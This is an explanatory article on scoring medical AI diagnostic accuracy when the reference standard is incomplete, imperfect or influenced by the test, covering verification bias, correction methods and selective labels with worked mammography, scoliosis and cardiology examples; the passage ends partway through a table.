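# Evaluating medical AI when the true diagnosis is missing, disputed or changed by the test

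## How a medical AI is scored against a reference standard

Diagnostic accuracy is how closely a medical test's results match patients' true condition. To measure it, researchers run the test on a group of patients, use the best other method available to establish who has the disease, and count how often the two results agree. They evaluate an artificial intelligence (AI) system that reads scans, tissue slides or medical records the same way they evaluate a blood test. This is difficult because, for many patients, nobody ever finds out for certain whether they have the disease.

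*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography AI on the X-ray images of 115,973 women whom five British screening services had examined, mostly in 2015 and 2016. A biopsy, in which a pathologist looks at a sample of breast tissue under a microscope, would settle most cases. But doctors take biopsies only from women whose images or symptoms worry them, and these services called back 4.0% of the women they screened. For the other 96%, there was usually no biopsy to show whether an all-clear from the AI was right.

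The UK screens women every three years, so the researchers looked for any cancer found within 39 months of the original images. They also required a later mammogram for most women, and generally replaced those who had none with similar women who did. They counted a woman as cancer-free if she had a later screen and no recorded cancer.

By this rule, 2,001 women had cancer. The screening services had found 876 of the cancers at the time. Another 336 were interval cancers, found after a clear result and before the next screen was due, and 789 were found at the next screen. The AI flagged about 800 of the 876, 84 of the 336 and 198 of the 789, or 54% of all the cancers. If only the 876 are counted, the figure is 91%.

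Both figures come from the same software and images. Which one is fairer depends on how many of the other 1,125 cancers were already detectable on the mammograms. Some probably were, because when the AI flagged a woman who later had an interval cancer, it pointed to the correct breast 88% of the time. Leaving those cancers out makes the AI look better than it is. Others may not have existed yet, and counting them as misses penalizes the AI for not finding something that was not in the image. For comparison, the first person to read each mammogram caught only 44% under the 39-month rule.

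The standard terms come from *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist of 30 items that every report of an accuracy study should contain. The **index test** is the test being evaluated, here the AI. The **target condition** is the disease or state that the index test should detect. The **reference standard** is the best available method for deciding whether a patient has the target condition; in the mammography study it was the cancer records and the 39-month wait. A **label** is the value that the reference standard assigns to one patient or image. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for test makers, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), a reference standard must also sort patients into exactly two groups, those with the condition and those without it, regardless of the index test's result. If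 a reference standard combines several methods, the rule for combining them is part of the standard.

### The two-by-two table

Once every patient has a label, scoring consists of counting. For example, an AI might return a positive or negative result for each of 10,000 patients, of whom 500 (5%) have the target condition according to the reference standard.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
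|---|---|---|---|
| **AI positive** | 400 true positives | 950 false positives | 1,350 |
| **AI negative** | 100 false negatives | 8,550 true negatives | 8,650 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the AI flags, here 400 / 500 = 80%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the AI clears, here 8,550 / 9,500 = 90%. Each is calculated from one column of the table, and the reference standard determines which column each person is in. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 400 / 1,350, or about 30%. It is calculated from one row.

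That last number is the one a patient with a positive result would want, and it is surprisingly low for an AI that is right about 90% of healthy people. The reason is that the healthy outnumber the sick by 19 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces 950 false alarms against 400 real cases. In general, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who have the condition,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

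With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value rises to 67% in a clinic where a fifth of patients have the condition and falls to 7.5% in a screening programme where one in a hundred people has it. In the mammography study, 1.7% of all the women had cancer by the 39-month rule, as did about one in seven of those the AI flagged.

The share of all results that are correct, here 8,950 out of 10,000, is a poor summary of the table, because a program that printed "negative" for everyone would get 9,500 right and miss every patient with the condition. Specificity alone is no better. An AI that flagged a tenth of patients at random would also have a specificity of 90%, but its sensitivity would be 10%. The FDA therefore wants sensitivity and specificity reported together.

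Bossuyt and colleagues point out that sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting, how patients present and which tests those patients have already had. Equipment matters too. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI flagged 10.9% of women on a newer model of mammography machine, against 6.3% on an older model from the same maker.

Most AI systems produce a score, and the user picks the threshold above which it counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of work from 2015 to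 2025, reports a pooled AUROC of about 0.89 for AI reading alone, and a range of 0.73 to 0.96 that a new programme might expect. AUROC depends on the labels as much as the two-by-two table does, because someone must decide which patients have the condition before their scores can be compared.

More patients make these figures more precise. With 500 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. With 5,000, the interval would narrow to about one point either side. It reflects only chance variation in which patients entered the study. If the reference standard misclassifies patients, a larger study narrows the interval around a biased estimate, and the FDA warns that adding subjects does not reduce this bias.

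### What serves as a reference standard

Doctors, laboratories and regulators settle, through opinion and practice, which method counts as the best available and so serves as the reference standard. *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, a primer for people who build medical AI, lists standards ranging from tissue examination to the judgement of a single reader (a clinician who interprets an image or case).

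Tissue examination is close to definitive for a lump that a surgeon has removed, but it works less well for endometriosis, a condition in which tissue resembling the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. *The problem with the 'truth'* (Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes why. Some surgeons burn lesions away instead of cutting them out, which leaves the pathologist nothing to examine. Samples can be too small or crushed, and some typical lesions do not meet the microscopic criteria. Although a positive sample establishes disease at that spot, a negative one does not rule out disease elsewhere in the pelvis. Tissue labels are also available only for people who had an operation.

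When researchers cannot get a tissue sample, they often score one test against a more accurate one. An AI that reads ultrasound for endometriosis might be scored against keyhole surgery. Surgery detects more endometriosis overall than any scan, but a surgeon cannot see through the wall of an ovary to a cyst inside it and may overlook deep disease under scar tissue. Ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) show both of these well, so the AI could correctly identify a buried lesion and be marked wrong because the surgeon missed it. However, scans miss much of the superficial disease. European and Australasian guidelines no longer name surgery as the gold standard for endometriosis, and nothing has clearly taken its place.

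Follow-up needs no procedure, so it can provide labels for people on whom no doctor would operate. It can establish whether disease surfaced within a certain period, but not whether the disease was there on the day of the test. It also takes a long time. When Kelly and colleagues later ran the AI at 12 screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting its output affect anyone's care, they could follow the women for only three months. They had 73 cancers among 9,266 women and no interval cancers to count.

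Many imaging studies use a panel of readers instead. In *Multi-Stage Cascaded Deep Learning-Based Model for Acute Aortic Syndrome Detection*, which concerns tears and bleeds in the wall of the body's main artery, three experienced radiologists read every scan independently and the majority decided. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that trained people see the same thing in these scans, but it doesn't show that their diagnosis is correct, since all three will call a scan clear if the disease leaves no mark on it.

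Researchers also combine methods within one study. For the Moscow system in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, two radiologists had to agree on every case. Tissue results supported their verdict for cancers, while the benign label relied on their agreement alone. The study excluded images on which they disagreed, so the AI was never given the cases that two specialists found hard.

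Using one reader costs less than using several, and reusing a reading already made for patient care costs least. *AI-Based Algorithm to Detect Heart and Lung Disease* describes a plan to take labels from reports that on-call radiologists, some still in training, wrote during routine care under a specialist's supervision. Software searches the reports for set phrases, and people check what it finds. Such a label shows what one doctor thought worth writing down at the time. If the doctor was looking for a clot in the lung and did not mention an enlarged heart, the omission is only weak evidence that the heart was normal.

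A diagnosis code in the patient's record is even less direct evidence of the patient's condition. Codes are plentiful and cost researchers almost nothing, but they show only that somebody entered them. *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models*, a study of free-text records, identifies the two kinds of error in any such source: conditions that patients have but nobody recorded, and recorded conditions that patients do not have.

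Toward the bottom of this list, "sensitivity" is no longer an accurate term. If a study compares the index test with something that does not qualify as a reference standard, the FDA calls the results *positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement*. The arithmetic is the same, but two tests can agree and both be wrong. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, applies the same rule to AI. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* goes further and treats agreement as all that most accuracy studies can measure, since the target condition is rarely certain. That is correct, strictly speaking, but agreement with a good biopsy is much stronger evidence of accuracy than agreement with a billing code. Calling a result "sensitivity" implies that the comparison was good enough to justify the term.

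### Why "reference standard" and not "ground truth"

Computer scientists usually call their labels "ground truth", and so do Kelly and colleagues. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) advises against the term because it suggests that someone knows the answer, when a medical label may be uncertain. Meteorologists coined it for what an observer sees on the ground, as opposed to what an instrument senses from far away. The checklist also discourages "gold standard", because many countries abandoned the monetary gold standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reserves "gold standard" for a method with 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity, which none of the methods described above always achieves.

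The name a study gives its reference standard matters less than what it reports about it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended the STARD checklist to studies whose index test is an AI. According to the project's protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the project began because much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared without AI-specific guidance. The core requirements for the reference standard date from the 2015 STARD checklist by Bossuyt and colleagues. Under that checklist, authors should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and justify the choice if alternatives exist. They should state whether they fixed its cut-offs in advance and whether the people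 who assigned the labels could see the index test's results. They should also account for unclear results and missing labels, and report the time between the index test and the reference standard and any treatment given in that interval.

For labels that come from human readers, Tejani and colleagues also ask for the number of readers, their qualifications and instructions, how much their labels varied, and how they resolved their differences. If software extracted the labels from written reports, authors should explain how. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues, 2026) lists poorly defined reference standards among the field's recurring weaknesses.

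### How labels fail

Every figure calculated from the two-by-two table assumes that each patient has a correct label. Some patients have no label because they never received the reference standard, and these patients are seldom a random sample. Some labels are wrong because the reference standard is imperfect, so some of the AI's correct answers are counted as errors and some of its errors as correct. Other labels are disputed because competent doctors read the same case differently or official definitions of the disease differ. The test can also change the label, either because its result influences the diagnosis or because it leads to treatment that prevents the outcome that would have proved the result right.

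## When only some patients get the reference test

**Verification** means giving a patient the reference standard. In many studies only some patients receive it, which is called **partial verification**. The result of the index test usually determines which patients do, just as a mammogram result determines which women have a biopsy.

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes some good reasons for not giving every patient the reference test. A surgeon can biopsy the hot spots on a scan for spreading cancer, but a clear scan doesn't show where to put the needle. Angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels that requires a catheter, can cause serious complications, so doctors consider it unethical to look for a lung clot this way in a patient who almost certainly has none. Other gaps are unexplained. In one prostate cancer study,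 145 of 1,000 men qualified for ultrasound and biopsy, but 54 of them never had the procedure.

The easiest way to handle patients without labels is to leave them out, or to count only the disease that the test found. Both are common in research on AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, covers 13 studies of mammography AI, only seven of which checked the women with negative results against a cancer registry. The other six reported only the cancers that screening had found.

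### Counting only the verified patients

Suppose that, of the 10,000 patients in the earlier table, doctors give the reference test to a random 90% of those the AI flagged and a random 10% of those it cleared.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI positive** | 360 | 855 | 135 | 1,350 |
| **AI negative** | 10 | 855 | 7,785 | 8,650 |

Among the verified patients, the AI flagged 360 of the 370 with the condition, so its sensitivity appears to be 97% instead of 80%. This happens because the study kept nine tenths of the cases the AI caught but only one tenth of those it missed. The AI cleared 855 of the 1,710 verified patients without the condition, so its specificity appears to be 50% instead of 90%.

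The verification rates affect the error only through their ratio. Here, flagged patients are nine times as likely to be verified as cleared patients. The AI flags 400 diseased patients for every 100 it misses, so its true odds of flagging a diseased patient are 4 to 1. Dropping the unverified patients multiplies these odds by nine, to 36 to 1, which raises the apparent sensitivity from 80% to 97%. It also divides the odds of clearing a healthy patient by nine, from 9 to 1 down to 1 to 1, which lowers the apparent specificity from 90% to 50%. Verifying half as many patients in each group would produce the same two errors.

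The predictive values stay the same. Among the verified patients, 360 of the 1,215 whom the AI flagged have the condition (30%), as do 10 of the 865 it cleared (1.2%). Both percentages match the full table because each uses only one row, and within a row the doctors chose at random which patients to verify.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published a way to use this in 1983. Their method applies the share of verified flagged patients who have the condition to everyone the AI flagged, which gives 1,350 × 360/1,215 = 400 patients with the condition. The same calculation for the patients the AI cleared gives 8,650 × 10/865 = 100. That leaves 950 flagged and 8,550 cleared patients without the condition. These counts match the original table and give a sensitivity of 400/500 = 80% and a specificity of 8,550/9,500 = 90%.

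In general, let n₁ be the number of patients the AI flags and n₀ the number it clears, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of verified patients in those two groups who have the condition. Then

sensitivity = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

specificity = n₀(1 − p₀) / (n₀(1 − p₀) + n₁(1 − p₁)).

The formula is Bayes' theorem with one substitution. The disease rates among all flagged patients and all cleared patients are unknown, so the formula uses the rates among the verified patients in each group.

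*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), a tutorial for the statistical language R, applies the correction to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for narrowed coronary arteries. Only 471 went on to angiography, the reference standard. Among them, the scan had flagged 195 of the 200 with the disease and cleared 39 of the 271 without it, for an apparent sensitivity of 97.5% and specificity of 14%. Correction lowers the sensitivity to 82% and raises the specificity to 59%.

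### A handful of missed cases

In the running example, the corrected sensitivity of 80% depends on 10 verified patients whom the AI cleared but who had the condition. Each represents 10 patients in the full group. If the doctors had found 5 such patients, the corrected number of missed cases would be 50 and the sensitivity would be 400/450, or 89%. If they had found 15, the sensitivity would be 400/550, or 73%. Chance alone makes the count vary over about that range.

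The formula for the standard error shows where the trouble lies. With m₁ = 360 and m₀ = 10 for the verified cases that the AI caught and missed, and n for all patients,

standard error = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) × √[ n/(n₁n₀) + (1 − p₁)/m₁ + (1 − p₀)/m₀ ].

The three terms under the root are 0.0009, 0.0020 and 0.0988. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the last one, which is large because m₀ is small. The corrected 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 90%. Full verification would have given 76.5% to 83.5%. A fully verified study would need only about 60 diseased patients to give an interval as wide as the corrected one.

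Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, argue that this makes the correction unusable for much of screening, where tests are designed to miss few cases. In their example of 500 patients, doctors biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal images. Corrected sensitivity is 57% if five of the 40 have cancer, 69% if three do, 87% if one does and 100% if none does. They cite a published study with the last result, which tested self-collected swabs from 435 women for the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Among the 122 women who had the reference examination, none with a negative swab had disease, so the corrected sensitivity was 100%, but one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

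In simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, 10% were verified, mostly those with high test results. The true AUROC was 0.75 and the corrected estimates averaged 0.76, so the correction removed the bias. But estimates from single studies ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, about as precise as a fully verified study of 100 people. A large study can give a more stable estimate if its verified patients include many missed cases. One heart-scan study verified only 13% of its 14,273 patients, but 32 of those verified were missed cases. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and would change only to 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

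### What the correction assumes

The calculation so far assumes that doctors choose at random which patients to test among those with the same AI result. Doctors seldom do this. For example, a doctor who can feel a lump will order a biopsy whatever the AI's output. Labels are **missing at random** if their absence depends only on recorded information, so the lump won't bias the results if it is in the data and the analysis accounts for it.

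Suppose that 650 of the 8,650 patients whom the AI cleared have symptoms, and that 40 of the 100 missed cases are among them. Doctors verify half of the patients with symptoms and find 20 cases in 325 people. They verify 5% of the other 8,000 and find 3 cases in 400. Pooling the two groups gives 23 cases in 725 people, which scales up to 274 missed cases among the 8,650 and a sensitivity of 59%. Scaling up each group separately gives 650 × 20/325 = 40 and 8,000 × 3/400 = 60 missed cases, which add up to the true 100.

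Inverse-probability weighting gives the same total. It weights each verified patient by the reciprocal of their chance of verification, so the 20 cases with symptoms count double and the 3 without count 20 times each, giving 20 × 2 + 3 × 20 = 100. When many factors are recorded, a regression model estimates each patient's chance of verification. The method's weakness is that the total can depend heavily on a few patients, as in this example, where three people account for 60 of the 100 missed cases.

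Multiple imputation fills in the missing labels. A model fitted to the verified patients estimates each unverified patient's probability of disease, and the computer randomly draws a label using that probability. It repeats this many times, calculates sensitivity in each completed dataset and averages the results. The variance of this average is the mean variance within the datasets plus (1 + 1/M) times the variance between them, where M is the number of datasets, so the confidence interval includes the uncertainty about the missing labels. Arifin and Yusof used 85 datasets for the heart scans, because about 82% of the labels were missing, and got a sensitivity of 80%. Another method combines a model of disease with a model of which patients get the reference test, and is valid in large samples if either model is correct.

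These methods usually agree. In a study of needle tests for breast lumps, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, sensitivity fell from 97% to 86% with Begg and Greenes's formula and to 87% with multiple imputation. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, which compared several screening tests for prostate cancer, also found that the two methods gave similar results. This agreement is weak evidence that either answer is right, because both methods make the same assumption. When Arifin and Yusof dropped this assumption and let verification of the heart patients depend on the disease itself, even after allowing for the scan result, sensitivity dropped to 71% and the positive predictive value rose from 46% to 66%.

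De Groot and colleagues point out that no check on the data can settle which answer to believe, because nobody recorded the information needed to do so. Unrecorded reasons for choosing who gets the reference test also bias the predictive values. Most thyroid nodules that surgeons leave in place never get a tissue diagnosis, and *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a 2026 review, found that partial verification was the most frequent source of bias in its field. Operated nodules are more often malignant than those left in place, so a study confined to them tends to overstate the positive predictive value and understate the negative one.

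When few labels are missing, researchers can calculate accuracy for every possible value of those labels instead of relying on an assumption about them. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) tested an AI that looks for eye damage in people with diabetes. The AI flagged all 25 patients known to need a referral, a sensitivity of 100%. But 33 of the roughly 1,050 patients lacked a complete reference standard, and the AI had cleared 15 of them. If one of those 15 needed a referral, sensitivity would be 96%, and if all of them did, it would be 62.5%. The worst case is unlikely, but 15 patients in about a thousand could lower sensitivity that much because the condition was rare.

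### Biopsy for some, follow-up for others

Researchers can also give every patient a label by using a second, less demanding reference standard for those who do not receive the preferred one. This is called **differential verification**. Typically, flagged patients get a biopsy and the rest are followed up. No patient is left out, but this may not fully solve the problem.

In the running example, suppose all 1,350 flagged patients have a biopsy that is always correct, and the other 8,650 have a year of follow-up. If 60 of the 100 missed cases cause symptoms within the year, the study counts 60 false negatives and labels the other 40 as healthy. Sensitivity becomes 400/460, or 87%, instead of 80%. Specificity rises only from 90.00% to 90.04%, because 40 extra patients make little difference to 8,550. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of sources of bias, states the general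 rule that both figures come out too high if positive results get the better reference standard.

The rule has an exception that matters for slow diseases. Follow-up can also pick up disease that began after the index test, as the 39-month rule for the British mammograms may have done, and this lowers measured sensitivity. Whether the two errors cancel depends on how long follow-up lasts and how fast the disease progresses, and there is no reason to expect that they will.

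A subtler problem arises if the two reference standards define the disease differently. de Groot and colleagues use appendicitis as their example. A pathologist who examines a removed appendix will notice even slight inflammation, whereas follow-up detects only cases that do not resolve on their own. Suppose that 200 patients have inflammation that would heal untreated, and that an AI that cannot recognise it flags 100 of them by chance. Those 100 have surgery, and the pathologist confirms inflammation in all of them, so they count as true positives. The other 100 are followed up, recover at home and count as true negatives, so the study scores all 200 guesses as correct.

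Real studies seldom allow a check on how much this matters, but one of elbow injuries did. The index test was whether patients could fully straighten the arm. Those who could not had an X-ray, and those who could received a phone call after 7 to 10 days. Against the plan, 181 patients with a normal test also had an X-ray. When de Groot and colleagues used these 181 to estimate what X-rays would have shown in everyone with a normal test, the negative predictive value fell below the 97% needed to rule out fractures safely. The estimate may be too low, since somebody presumably had a reason to X-ray those particular patients.

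*Evaluating diagnostic accuracy in the face of multiple reference standards* (2013), by Naaktgeboren and colleagues, sorts differential verification into types because they carry different risks. To judge a study, a reader needs to know which patients received which reference standard and how accurate the weaker one is. In *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues warn that some researchers mistakenly describe differential verification as a composite reference standard, which is a fixed rule that combines several tests into one label and applies to every patient.

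Of the 51 statistical methods for missing verification that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found, only three deal with differential verification, and these must also estimate how often the weaker reference standard is wrong. It is simpler to report the results separately for each reference standard, as de Groot and colleagues recommend. In the running example, a study could accurately report that biopsy confirmed disease in 30% of flagged patients and that 0.7% of the others developed symptoms within a year, without calculating a pooled sensitivity.

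### Verifying a random sample of the negatives

If researchers randomly choose which of the AI's negatives to verify, the unverified patients' labels are missing at random by design. The researchers know each patient's chance of verification exactly, so they don't need to model it.

Developers who check only a sample of patients have to account for the sampling rates in their analysis. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) deals with software that searches medical records for patients with a given disease. In its worked example, the software flags 100 of 1,100 patients, and reviewers read the charts of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients. They find the disease in 49 and 3 respectively. Each flagged chart represents two patients and each unflagged chart represents twenty, so the sensitivity is 98/(98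 + 60), or 62%. Ignoring the sampling rates would give 49/52, or 94%. Developers who audit equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patients can make this mistake even when no doctor has withheld a test.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China*, used random verification to evaluate school screening for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine. An AI measured the shape of each child's back with a 3D camera, and staff examined the child by hand. The reference standard was an X-ray, which would be hard to justify for all 5,026 children when most were healthy. All 185 children who stayed positive on a repeat screen were X-rayed, and 160 had scoliosis. The researchers also X-rayed 300 randomly chosen children from the 4,841 who screened negative, and found 2 more cases.

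Counting only the X-rayed children gives a sensitivity of 160/162, or 98.8%. Each of the 300 represents about 16 children, so the 2 missed cases among them represent about 32, and the corrected sensitivity is about 160/192, or 83.2%. The correction raises specificity from 92.3% to 99.5%. These figures describe the whole procedure, including the manual examination, not just the AI.

The corrected 83.2% is the better figure, but it depends on just two cases among 300 children. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.08% to 2.4%, which would mean between 4 and 116 missed cases among the 4,841, and a sensitivity between 98% and 58%. X-rays were also voluntary, so the 300 represent the rest only if families who accepted were similar to those who might have refused.

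Halving the width of such an interval takes about four times as many verified negatives. In the table of 10,000, reducing the uncertainty to about five points either side would take some 3,500 instead of 865. If the AI produces a score, researchers can reduce that number somewhat, because missed cases tend to lie just below the threshold. They can verify a large share of the patients in that range and a small share of those with very low scores, then weight each verified patient according to the known chance of selection.

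### Verifying everyone who is positive on either of two tests

Often the practical question is whether an AI finds more disease than the test already in use, which is easier to answer. In a paired design, every patient has both tests, and researchers give the reference standard to everyone who is positive on at least one, but not to those who are negative on both. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* calls this "verification of only positive tests".

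Suppose that a radiologist also reads the scans of the 500 diseased patients in the running example.

| Patients with the condition | Radiologist positive | Radiologist negative |
|---|---|---|
| **AI positive** | a = 320 | b = 80 |
| **AI negative** | c = 30 | d = 70, never verified |

The sensitivity of the AI is (a + b)/(a + b + c + d), and that of the radiologist is (a + c)/(a + b + c + d). The study cannot calculate either, because it does not observe d. But both fractions have the same denominator, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

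relative sensitivity = (a + b)/(a + c) = 400/350 = 1.14.

The AI finds 14% more cases than the radiologist, whatever the number of cases both miss (d). Leaving d out of the denominators would give sensitivities of 400/430 = 93% for the AI and 350/430 = 81% for the radiologist, when the true values are 80% and 70%. The 93% and 81% are upper limits. The difference between the two sensitivities is also unknown because it depends on d.

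The same cancellation works for false positives. If the AI wrongly flags 950 healthy patients and the radiologist 570, the ratio of their false-positive rates is 1.67. The separate rates are also nearly known, because there are so many healthy patients. The AI's specificity would be 90.1% if d were zero and 89.9% if d were 200. In screening for a rare disease, absolute sensitivity is therefore the one important measure that the paired design leaves unknown.

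The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD applied this design to AI by having two radiologists and an AI read the same women's mammograms. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) reported it in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review that covers the trial, 58,344 women came for screening between April 2021 and June 2022. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers and the two radiologists found 250, a ratio of 1.04 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). For the AI alone against two radiologists, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a ratio of 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04).

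If these women had 300 cancers in total, the sensitivities were 87% for the radiologist with AI and 83% for the two radiologists. If they had 500, the sensitivities were 52% and 50%. The ratio of the sensitivities is 1.04 in both cases, and the trial's counts fit both equally well.

Mammography studies also depart from the design, because some women with a positive result from one reader never have a biopsy. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), images flagged by either radiologist or by the AI went to a consensus meeting, where it was decided who needed more tests. If people at the meeting dismiss flags raised only by the AI more readily than flags raised only by a radiologist, some of the cancers in cell b go unverified and the ratio understates the AI's advantage.

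Some researchers also estimate absolute sensitivity by assuming that d is close to zero. The cervical study did so on the ground that a woman who is negative on three different tests almost certainly has no disease. This assumption is more plausible for three tests that look for different signs than for two readers of one X-ray. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, an analysis of trials with two screening tests, reports that three factors determine the size of the bias: the chance that both tests miss the same case, how common the disease is, and how many participants undergo the follow-up procedure.

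Researchers can estimate d by also giving the reference test to a random sample of the patients who are negative on both tests. In the example, if the AI and the radiologist had 200 false positives in common, about 8,250 patients would be negative on both tests, and verifying 500 of these patients would find about four cases.

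## When doctors' own judgement decides who is tested

Researchers who rely on hospital records cannot choose who gets the reference test. A patient has a label only if a doctor ordered a test, and the doctor's reasons are only partly recorded. This is the problem of **selective labels**, which Lakkaraju and colleagues described in 2017. For example, an emergency doctor may order a test based on how grey and sweaty a patient looks and how she describes her pain, but her record may contain only her age, a two-word complaint and the test result.

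Corrections that assume labels are missing at random can fail when doctors choose whom to test for reasons they don't record. The Begg and Greenes correction worked in the running example because doctors picked at random which of the AI's negatives to test. Suppose they had instead picked patients who looked ill, and their 865 tests had found 40 of the 100 missed cases instead of 10. The correction would still multiply by ten, giving an estimate of 400 missed cases and a sensitivity of 50%, when the true figures are 100 and 80%. Weighting and multiple imputation would go wrong in the same way, because the records don't show how the 865 tested patients differed from the 7,785 untested ones.

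The error can also be in the other direction. Arifin and Yusof mention doctors who withhold the test because they have already judged whether the patient has the disease. If the AI cleared some patients whom doctors thought too obviously ill to need a test, those missed cases have no label, so the corrected sensitivity is too high.

Statisticians call such labels *missing not at random*. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) describes selection models for them, in which the chance of verification depends on the unobserved disease status. To use one, analysts need to know how much more likely doctors are to test an ill patient than a healthy one with the same record. They cannot estimate this from the data without further assumptions, so they usually try a range of values and report how the result changes.

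### What the data show without assumptions

An analyst can also make no assumptions about the unverified patients. In the running example, doctors confirmed 360 cases among the patients the AI flagged and left 135 unverified. Among the patients it cleared, they confirmed 10 cases and left 7,785 unverified. Sensitivity is lowest if all 135 are well and all 7,785 are ill, at 360/(360 + 10 + 7,785) = 4.4%. It is highest in the opposite case, at (360 + 135)/(360 + 135 + 10) = 98.0%. Every value in between is consistent with the data, and enrolling more patients in the same way would not narrow the range.

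Specificity and positive predictive value are less uncertain, with ranges of 46% to 91% and 27% to 37%. The range for positive predictive value is narrow because it concerns only flagged patients, and doctors verified nine tenths of them. A study with selective labels can therefore provide useful information about flagged patients even when it provides almost none about sensitivity.

It is implausible that all 7,785 patients with a clear result are ill. A realistic assumption about how many are ill narrows the range by the amounts shown in the table. The table leaves out the sampling uncertainty from having only 10 confirmed missed cases.

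| Assumption about the unverified patients | Possible sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 98% |
| All but 85 of the 7,785 cleared patients went untested for reasons unrelated to their health | 29% to 84% |
| Disease is at most twice and at least half as common as in verified patients with the same AI result | 67% to 89% |
| Disease is no more common than in verified patients with the same AI result | 78% to 98% |
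| Disease is exactly as common as in verified patients with the same AI result | 80% |

*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) sorts missing results by cause to estimate how common HIV was in Malawi. Some results were missing because staff had handled the data carelessly, and others because people had moved away during the survey. The study treats these people as a random sample and assumes nothing about the rest, so the range of possible estimates narrows more when more of the missing results have causes like these. In the running example, the range stays wide even when most do. If doctors deliberately left just 85 of the 8,650 cleared patients untested, sensitivity could still be anywhere from 29% to 84%.

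A more useful assumption is that doctors first test the patients most likely to have the disease. Doctors found 10 cases among the 865 patients they tested after the AI had cleared them, so the other 7,785 cleared patients would contain at most 90, and sensitivity could not be below 360/460, or 78%. The assumption is often reasonable, but it fails if doctors skip the test for people who are obviously ill.

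Collecting more labels also narrows the range if they come from the right patients. Testing all 135 unverified patients the AI flagged would barely change the range for sensitivity, because almost all the uncertainty is about the patients it cleared. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for the average loss in a model's worst cases, then ranks the outcomes still to be collected by how much ambiguity each would remove relative to the cost of collecting it.

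### Testing for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) found a way to learn about untested patients without guessing their test results. They analysed 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a highly ranked US hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. At each visit, doctors decided whether to test for a new blockage in the arteries that feed the heart. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist puts an instrument into those arteries and X-rays them with dye. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise.

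Doctors ordered one of these tests in 3% of visits. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then had bypass surgery or received a stent, a tube that holds an artery open. This happened after 14.6% of tests. They trained a model to predict this outcome from 16,405 characteristics the hospital had recorded by the start of the visit. They divided the tested patients kept out of training into fifths by predicted risk.

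| Predicted risk | Tests that were positive | Cost per life-year gained | Share of all visits at this risk in which doctors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
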